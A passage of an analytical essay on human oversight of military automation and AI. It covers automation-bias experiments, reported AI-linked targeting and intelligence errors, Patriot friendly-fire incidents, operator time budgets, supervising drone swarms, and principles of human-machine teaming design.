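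If the 9.5 sound recommendations that the reviewer rejects are for optional strikes on supply lorries, the military loses some opportunities. If they are for intercepting incoming missiles, people die because the reviewer was too sceptical.

### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Few researchers have run experiments on how military participants treat a machine's advice. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

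In each round, the cadets gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

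The main results are for advice attributed to AI in the five easier rounds, where people could find the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of trials with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
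| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to adopt a wrong answer. They switched answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm mattered much less to them than testing did. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets seem to have used the information they had about when the adviser might fail, as a supervisor of an opaque system has to do.

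It isn't clear that military training caused the difference, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin accept that they can't prove it did. The public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The public also answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

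They also measured *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to trust one's own judgement over a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. By their count, it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But the count seems to include people who were right from the start. Roughly half of the advice was correct, so algorithm aversion in 44.4% of all trials would mean that cadets "rejected" almost nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. Since cadets usually identified the aircraft correctly in practice, correct advice would mostly have matched their first answer, leaving them nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer, so it is weak evidence that distrust is a bigger problem than automation bias.

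The comparison group came from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which gave the task to 9,000 adults. Over-reliance varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar pattern in research on technology generally, where people with no knowledge may fear and reject a new device, while those with slight familiarity may trust it too much. A short introductory course could therefore make some operators worse supervisors. But the survey provides little evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered its questions about AI correctly.

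### Random advice on whether to kill

Other experiments have found much more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone campaign, first reminding participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures of places, each with a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. Each picture appeared for about two-thirds of a second. One then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall what the symbol had been, rate their confidence, hear a robot's opinion, answer again, and decide whether to fire a missile.

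The robot told participants that it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whatever they had answered.

| Result | Experiment 1 (135 people, in person) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
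| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized machine in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second experiment, participants changed 65.1% of their answers with a plain device that displayed its opinion in a text box, compared with 67.9% with a talking humanoid. Participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and those who thought it more intelligent changed their answers more often.

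Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They had seen each picture only briefly, were on average about 55% confident in their first answers, and never learned whether the robot had been right. They could have noticed that it disagreed with them suspiciously often, but a better observer would also have disagreed fairly often. The results therefore fit the claim that people need independent evidence to catch errors. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially been about 66% confident, compared with about 49% for those who gave in.

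Differences in the evidence participants had probably also explain much of the gap between these results and the West Point study's. In the easier West Point rounds, cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed, while the West Point estimates for wrong advice include people whose first answer was already wrong. Wood and Rebera argue that trained judgement can make up for much of what users don't know about an opaque system. The cadets' results give this some support, but only for a task in which they could see what they were judging.

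Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such methods reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. These methods may help, but independent thought is of limited use to people who have little evidence to consider. Holbrook and colleagues' own participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it.

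In both experiments, people answered before hearing from the machine. Operators of real systems often see the machine's label first, so they may defer even more than these participants did. But Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military procedures and that their participants had no relevant expertise.

Real reviewers may also have trouble learning how far to trust a machine. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes laboratory studies in which participants find out after each decision whether they and the machine were right, and come to trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. Someone reviewing military targets may not find out for months, if ever, whether a decision was right.

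Distrust can also do harm, but it can be difficult to identify after an accident. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. This overstates the evidence. Aegis had the right data, but the captain acted on what the crew told him. The available records don't show that he saw a correct identification from the computer and overruled it.

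### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and according to CNN's sources, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials discovered that the report was wrong. One source thought it had "almost started a war".

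*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write up the result in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work.

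No autonomous weapon was involved, and people made every decision to act. But those who received the report were in much the same position as an officer who sees only an alarm. They had a conclusion in a trustworthy format and, at first, nothing to compare it with. The military called off the operation after officials went back to the underlying intelligence. This human check came very late, but it worked because the officials examined the evidence instead of the report.

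Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias, and it may be one. Defense One (2026) reported on research at the Wharton business school in which people using chatbots spent less and less time checking the results and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong. But the published facts don't establish that the analyst did this. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. By early October, nobody had publicly explained how the chatbot reached its conclusion. It may have invented a detail, misread the manifest or combined accurate records about different cargoes, or the intelligence it received may already have been wrong. It is unclear whether the analyst checked anything or had reason to doubt the answer.

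Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. If she is right, a rule requiring every report to list its original sources might have helped, whether or not the analyst was biased towards the machine.

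CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not specify where the ship was going. It is also not known what first made officials look again. If it was a routine check, the military has a safeguard that it can improve and use earlier, but if one official happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get further.

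## Too little time and too many machines for one person

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to go back to the original intelligence. An air defence crew may have a minute or less, and may have to divide it among several tracks. Even an operator with good evidence and the skill to interpret it may not reach a decision before the missile hits.

### The time budget

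A person can stop an automated engagement only if:

*time to notice + understand + decide + act < time left before the last point of abort*

The last point of abort is the latest moment when a command can still change the outcome. That moment is at launch, unless the crew can destroy its own missile in flight, in which case it is just before impact.

Suppose a system like Patriot is in automatic mode with a review period of 30 seconds. The computer labels an object a hostile missile when it is 60 km away and approaching at 800 metres a second. After 30 seconds the object has covered 24 km, and the system launches an interceptor. The interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, so the interceptor and the object close the remaining 36 km in 20 seconds. If the label is wrong, the operator has 50 seconds to find out and stop the engagement.

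| Step | What the operator does | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the new hostile track | 5 |
| Understand | Checks its height, speed and route, and asks another unit about it | 30 |
| Decide | Weighs the risk of being wrong either way | 10 |
| Act | Gives the command to abort | 3 |
| Total | | 48 |

The operator succeeds with two seconds to spare. Understanding takes most of the time, so a louder alarm or a quicker switch would help little. Halving the time to notice and act would save four seconds, while halving the time to understand would save 15. The abort would come too late if the other unit took three seconds longer to answer the radio, or if the object were twice as fast, which would leave the operator only about 35 seconds.

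These delays are invented, and real ones vary widely with how closely the operator has been following events.

If the operator runs out of time to check a target, a weapon in automatic mode fires at it anyway, while one in semi-automatic mode waits for approval and can let a real missile through.

### The Tornado shot down over Kuwait

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, instantly killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

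The pilot had just begun descending towards the airfield, at about 18,000 feet. The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated a radar-homing anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot's computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path and partly by the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missile models from all over the world, and the descending jet met them. The crew challenged the track electronically, got no reply and fired.

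The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the equipment answered a challenge during the flight. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a unit without power presumably couldn't have answered in that mode either.

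The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider airspace. They therefore lacked much of what they needed to understand the track, which was the longest step in the time budget.

The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion, not that the computer fired by itself. According to Scharre, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and the operator authorised the launch.

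Accounts of the timing differ. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal (2004) says they had less than a minute, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and fired when the jet was 25 km away. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the jet's destruction, which would include the interceptor's flight and any time before the crew recognised the threat.

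A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry expected the computer to reclassify the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the crew believed an anti-radiation missile was heading for them, and a real one flying at 800 metres a second would cover 25 km in 31 seconds. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

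The crew most needed to know how rare real missiles were. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites the Defense Science Board's figures for the first 30 days of the war: nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter, and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the computer mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms for every nine real attacks, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. The inquiry found that the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

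The Army later changed its practice. According to Brookings, crews may now engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The change protects a jet that the computer identifies as an aircraft, but would not by itself protect one that the computer misidentifies as an anti-radiation missile, as happened with the Tornado.

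### How much damage a failure can do

Scharre compares weapons by their *damage potential*, the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. It depends on how dangerous each wrong attack would be and how long the failure lasts, as well as on how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it has and how far it can reach. A simplified version counts only the attacks:

*wrong attacks before correction = wrong attacks per minute × minutes until correction*

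A battery that fires at four friendly aircraft a minute and takes two minutes to stop could attack eight. Five batteries with the same software, in the same conditions, could attack 40. If nobody could intervene, they could continue until they ran out of missiles. If a person has to approve each launch, there may be only one wrong attack before somebody notices.

By this measure, an operator can be useful without preventing the first mistake. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war destroyed friendly aircraft, and Scharre argues that a Patriot system nobody could stop might have destroyed many more. The Tornado was shot down after its flight path looked misleading and its IFF failed, and the same combination could easily have occurred again among so many flights. Patriot crews had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

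The argument assumes that people find out about a mistake before they approve the next attack. A Patriot crew may learn within minutes that a jet is missing, but a team that approves strikes on distant buildings may not learn for weeks who was inside, and could repeat the mistake many times before then.

### When machines react to one another

Failures can spread when automated systems respond to each other faster than people can follow. Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. US regulators blamed an automated program that made a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours, which set off rapid selling by other programs. Prosecutors later partly blamed a London trader accused of manipulating the market, and researchers still disagree about the causes.

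Stock exchanges now use *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. More than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre thinks a person who approves each engagement can do the same for weapons, because one failure then can't lead straight to the next. If two countries' drones meet at sea and one fires by mistake, a pause for human approval gives the other side a chance to recognise that it was an accident.

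A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but nobody can halt all sides in a war. A side that pauses alone may lose its ships while it waits. People may also be too slow to contribute anything. Scharre noted in 2016 that a human partner improved a chess computer's play in long games, but added nothing and could introduce errors when each move was limited to 30 to 60 seconds.

A person in the chain doesn't always stop a mistaken attack, either, because they need enough time and some reason to suspect an error. On 25 March 2003, three days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. Like the Patriot crew in the Tornado incident, the pilot had to respond to what looked like an imminent attack. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, but nobody died.

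Some safeguards work at machine speed. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells fired at bases, automatically creates a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. An operator also confirms each target.

### How many machines one person can supervise

*Fan-out* is the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as one way to measure how much of a user's attention a robot takes. Its usual formula is:

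*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to correct it. If a drone can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle 4 ÷ 1 + 1, or five, drones. This number is called fan-out. While the first drone flies alone, the operator spends a minute on each of the other four and then returns to it.

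This schedule keeps the operator busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Four of these drones would take 80% of the operator's time and three would take 60%, so three is a safer number than five.

The formula also assumes that drones never have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to interaction time, because a drone may need help while the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed the problem. Switching between drones also takes time, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

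| Assumptions for a drone that needs 60 seconds of attention | Calculation in seconds | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| No switching or waiting | 240 ÷ 60 + 1 | 5.0 |
| 20 seconds to switch | 240 ÷ 80 + 1 | 4.0 |
| 20 seconds to switch and 60 seconds of waiting | 240 ÷ 140 + 1 | 2.7 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulation. Twelve people, most with some military or flying experience, each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Including the delays lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the computer helped. Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones, occurred because operators didn't notice that a drone needed attention.

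One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. This advice was meant to save attention, but in the harder sessions users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Another version armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even with that much automation, delays lowered predicted fan-out by 36%. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

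Averages don't show that several machines may need help at once. If five drones find possible targets at the same moment and each needs a minute of checking, the last waits four minutes. A weapon's neglect time is also hard to know. A drone with a navigation fault may drift off course gradually, but one that is about to attack the wrong vehicle can fly perfectly until it fires.

### One commander and about 100 robots

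The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested much larger groups in six field exercises in mock towns under its OFFSET programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team at the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main test days, a commander in a virtual reality headset supervised 81 to 93 real drones and ground robots, together with 30 to 125 simulated ones. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

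According to Oregon State University, the commander chose a "play", much as a quarterback does, and made small adjustments rather than steering the robots. The team had written a mission plan in advance. When the commander ordered a building searched, software could choose suitable vehicles nearby, which then found their own routes. The commander mostly supervised a few groups and tasks, which helps explain how one person could handle far more machines than the one to 12 aircraft in the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed.

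The researchers used wearable sensors to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour out of nearly 17 hours, reached the level they counted as overload. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the commanders as crossing that threshold "frequently", which would fit if the overload came in many short peaks.

This result may be hard to repeat with ordinary soldiers. The only two commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and relayed radio messages. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model instead of measuring it, though much of the commander's job was looking. Both commanders worked together on the largest swarm, which had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles,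 and the researchers recorded no workload data for it.

Targets were also unusually easy to identify. Printed tags represented enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table. Adams and colleagues provide good evidence that an expert can launch and redirect a swarm, but the commanders never had to judge whether a robot had mistaken a civilian for an enemy.

### Drone crews in Ukraine

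In Ukraine, a small attack drone has often needed several people. A pilot steers it through its camera, while others may navigate, prepare the explosives or watch the area from a second drone. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to let small groups of drones coordinate an attack. A typical group had one scout and two bombers, and needed a crew of three instead of nine. Going from three people per drone to one would greatly help an army short of soldiers, but it is still far from one person for 100 drones.

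Many drones now also steer themselves over the last stretch. The pilot selects a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming or low ground cuts the radio link, as often happens near the target. This reduces the pilot's workload, but it can also mean that the last chance to abort comes earlier. A drone flying at 100 km an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. The pilot can use most of those seconds to turn away from a civilian who appears beside the target, but not if the link has failed at 500 metres.

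Such a drone isn't an autonomous weapon as long as a person selects its target. Scharre would call it "fail-safe" if, after losing contact, it attacks only targets that people have already approved, and "fail-deadly" if it may then choose new ones. Even a fail-safe drone can kill someone who was not there when the pilot approved the attack.

### Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day

Target review has a time budget too. American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. They used the Maven Smart System, software that brings together intelligence from many sources and helps people find and prioritise targets. If all the checking took place that day, the average time available was:

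*minutes per target = reviewers working at once × 1,440 ÷ number of targets*

If 1,000 targets must be checked in 24 hours, one reviewer working nonstop would have 86 seconds for each, and 20 would have almost 29 minutes. If a proper check takes two hours, the same targets need 2,000 hours of review, or about 83 people working at all times. Software that finds targets faster leaves less time for each check unless reviewers are added too.

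But a count of strikes doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed them. The number of reviewers is not public, and armed forces usually prepare many of their opening targets long before a war. They can check a fixed building for months, and again on the morning of the attack. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions. The advocacy group ARI argues that having a human in the loop becomes meaningless as decision times shrink. This argument is most convincing for moving targets and incoming missiles. For a building, the time limit usually comes from the pace commanders have chosen.

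### The school in Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds. At least 123 of the dead were children. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

Most of what is public about the causes of the strike on the Iranian school comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as the contributing factors Bloomberg reported. The headline mentions only AI, which is one of several causes on that list.

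Outdated data could have caused the strike without any AI. If a file still listed the building as a military site, an analyst working from paper could have put it on the target list. Software that only passed on the old record would have added little to the error. AI would have contributed more if it had raised the site's priority, or if analysts had skipped a check because they relied on its recommendation.

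Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That makes the software part of the process, but people might have missed the mistake without it too. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but it is still unclear what that person knew and how long they had to decide. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its review, and the role of AI remained unresolved.

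The staffing cuts may matter as much as the software. Erfan describes a "gutted" civilian protection office and an AI system that does work that once took analysts hours. If both descriptions are accurate, the military increased the number of targets it could produce while losing people who might have questioned those targets.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software could do this job well, since it can flag every record with old imagery faster than people can. It would still need new images to compare with the old ones, and someone would need time to act on its warnings.

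The military could also use the time that software saves for more checking, so faster targeting need not harm more civilians. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm increased. This does not show that the software caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and carried out more of them.

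### The dispute over Lavender

The most specific public claim about review times concerns Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Abraham also reported that the system had an error rate of about 10%.

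One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, the review would take more than 6,000 hours. Confirming that someone is a man could catch some errors, such as a phone that had passed to a woman in the family, but it could not distinguish a male militant from a male civilian. If the error rate was right and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

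The Israeli military disputed this account and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The accounts could be partly compatible if the rules required a full examination and some units skipped it. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how often they rejected one would help settle this, but they are not public. The 20-second figure is one officer's description rather than a measured average, and the number of people marked doesn't show how many were attacked.

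### When close supervision lets missiles through

Requiring a person to approve each shot can cause a defence to fail. Suppose 12 missiles approach a ship together at 800 metres a second, and its crew first sees them 60 km away. The ship has to hit each one at least 10 km out, and an interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch every interceptor within about 52 seconds. If one operator takes 10 seconds to approve each shot, the ship engages five missiles and the other seven get through. In automatic mode, with a launch every three seconds, it can engage all 12.

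Such *saturation attacks*, which send more weapons than a defender can handle at once, are the best argument for automatic fire. According to Scharre, more than 30 countries have defences that can be set to fire without waiting for approval. These systems mostly protect occupied ships, bases and vehicles, aim at objects instead of people, and have crews close enough to disable them physically. The crew can also make much of the decision beforehand, by limiting the system to targets with certain directions, speeds and heights.

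The argument is weaker if one of the 12 tracks is a friendly jet. Automatic fire may then kill its crew, while slow approval may lead to the loss of the ship. More operators would help only if each knows which tracks to take and they don't all need to consult the same busy officer. Pausing the system after, say, six automatic launches would limit the damage from a software failure, but an enemy who learned of the limit could use it up by sending six cheap decoys first.

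The war in Iraq shows how hard it is to choose the mode in advance. The Army expected heavy missile attacks and prepared Patriot crews to rely on automation, but the crews spent most of the war with many friendly aircraft overhead. Crews and commanders needed to notice that the threat differed from the one they had trained for and allow more time for checking. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would make using a single setting for both even riskier.

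Commanders can sometimes gain time by accepting more risk to equipment. Larry Lewis, a researcher cited by Brookings, suggests that an uncrewed system could wait or move closer to check a suspected threat, even if the enemy might destroy it. A commander can risk losing a drone or an unattended radar to avoid killing a friendly pilot. That choice is much harder when a suspected missile is heading for a ship with several hundred people on board.

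## Designing machines to work as members of a team

Adding operators or slowing the pace of targeting gives people more time, but their job is still to watch a machine and step in when it goes wrong. *Human-machine teaming* means designing machines so that they and their operators depend on each other's work and can follow and adjust to each other. Armed forces often use the term more loosely. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) applies it to almost any use of AI alongside people, from drone swarms to software that sorts intelligence. By that definition, Patriot crews were part of human-machine teams in 1987. The narrower definition is more useful for preventing mistaken launches because it sets requirements that a design can fail to meet.

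### From dividing the work to connecting it

Designers of supervisory control start by dividing a task between a person and a machine. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues that this leaves out much of what makes joint work succeed. It starts instead from *interdependence*, the relationships through which people and machines manage what they need from each other.

Some of these needs are "hard", meaning that the task is impossible unless someone meets them. Patriot's computer has no record of the corridors allied aircraft will use until a person enters them. Others are "soft", meaning that one party could manage without the help but would do better with it. A warning that the IFF equipment is displaying old replies is soft help, since *Gettysburg* tracked and fired without it. A list of who performs which function would leave out such a warning.

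Meeting one need can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a crew that relies on a computer for identification needs a way to find out when the computer's labels are unreliable.

Johnson and colleagues reduce the design problem to three requirements that apply to both the human and the machine. *Observability* means that each can see and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. *Predictability* means that each acts consistently enough for the other to plan around it. *Directability* means that each can influence the other's actions, by a command or something milder, such as a warning.

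These requirements build on an earlier list in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), which starts from how people work together. Partners enter a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital gives such notice by switching on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal driving.

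| Requirement | Challenges from the 2004 list | What it could mean for a Patriot crew |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Reveal status and intentions; interpret signals; manage attention | The console warns that readying a launcher will cause a launch |
| Predictability | Keep the compact; have adequate models of teammates; be mutually predictable | Operators know that the computer may relabel a track they have marked "unknown" |
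| Directability | Accept direction; negotiate goals | An operator can protect one aircraft without switching off the radar |

The other two challenges are to plan collaboratively, which runs through the whole approach, and to limit the time and effort that coordinating takes. That effort is easy to overlook. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether a staff officer had noticed it, so he telephoned to check. The call restored common ground, which the crew of *Vincennes* had lacked, but it took up the commander's time.

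The requirements can also work against each other. A machine that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict, and the operator may then hesitate to adapt in return. More information on a screen makes the machine easier to observe but leaves the operator less attention for everything else. Johnson and colleagues therefore want designers to provide only as much of each quality as the task needs.

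To work out how much is enough, they list every step of a task, what it requires, who could perform it and who could help. A colour code marks where a performer is unreliable and a partner could make up for it. They used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 DARPA competition in which 26 teams from eight countries guided a simulated robot through three disaster-relief tasks. Their institute's team came first. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much was due to the method and how much to the programmers' skill, and nobody in the competition was trying to deceive the robot.

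### A drone that loses its link during an attack

Suppose a crew has approved an attack on a radar truck. The drone is one minute from impact when jamming cuts its link to the crew. A few seconds later, the crew learns from another source that a bus has stopped beside the truck.

Because the crew can no longer observe the drone, it has to be designed to report beforehand which object it is tracking, how long it has left to fly, and whether the link is weakening. The drone's software, in turn, can't distinguish a crew that is content for the attack to continue from one whose order to abort isn't arriving, because it receives no message in either case. If the software is designed to continue unless it receives an abort order, the drone attacks in both cases.

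Designers can remove this ambiguity by having the ground station send a regular permission signal. Suppose the drone breaks off if 15 seconds pass without one:

*distance flown before breaking off = speed × waiting time*

At 30 metres a second, the drone travels 450 metres during the wait. The drone in the example turns away with 1,350 metres to go, and the people on the bus survive. If the jamming had begun when the drone was less than 450 metres from the truck, the drone would have hit it before the wait was over. Reducing the wait to five seconds would shrink that distance to 150 metres, but brief interference would then cancel more attacks. An enemy could also use a jammer to protect any truck.

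The crew can't steer the drone after the link fails, but they can still predict what it will do if they know the rule. They can work out when it will turn away, and if it always returns at a set height along a set route, they can warn friendly aircraft. A drone that assessed the situation and chose whether to attack, circle or return might make a better choice on average, but the crew would have to guess what it had chosen. The crew has to be predictable too. If they send soldiers to the truck because they assume the attack is off, the soldiers may arrive before the 15 seconds have passed.

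Directability now depends entirely on instructions given in advance. The crew might allow the drone to continue without a link if the truck is in an empty desert, but forbid this if the truck is beside a road. The interface could prompt the crew to choose before each attack. A single factory setting would be simpler but would suit some attacks badly.

### Displays that show state, reasoning and forecast

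The main method for making a machine observable is *transparency*, which in this research means showing operators what a machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory based a model of transparency on the three levels of situation awareness. The display gives the machine's current state and goals at the first level, the reasoning behind them at the second, and the predicted outcome and its uncertainty at the third. The drone's display might show that the drone is tracking the truck, chose the northern approach because hills block the southern one, and will probably lose its link 20 seconds before impact.

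*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on people directing several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software assistant recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the assistant's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Participants who always took its advice would have failed nine of their 24 missions.

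Participants performed better as transparency increased, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. Mercado and colleagues contrasted this with earlier research, in which transparency had improved performance but also slowed decisions and increased workload. Part of the benefit may depend on how the assistant failed. Once participants could see what a plan was based on, they could more easily notice that it conflicted with something they had been told. A crew without that extra knowledge would benefit less. The assistant was also wrong so often that participants had good reason to check it.

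Other experiments are less consistent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies, including this one, for Australia's defence science agency. Showing a machine's reasoning generally helped performance, but in some of the studies adding still more information made it worse. Transparency didn't seem to affect response time or reported workload, so it won't necessarily slow decisions. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, which rose when the display included reasoning and predictions, but not when it also showed uncertainty.

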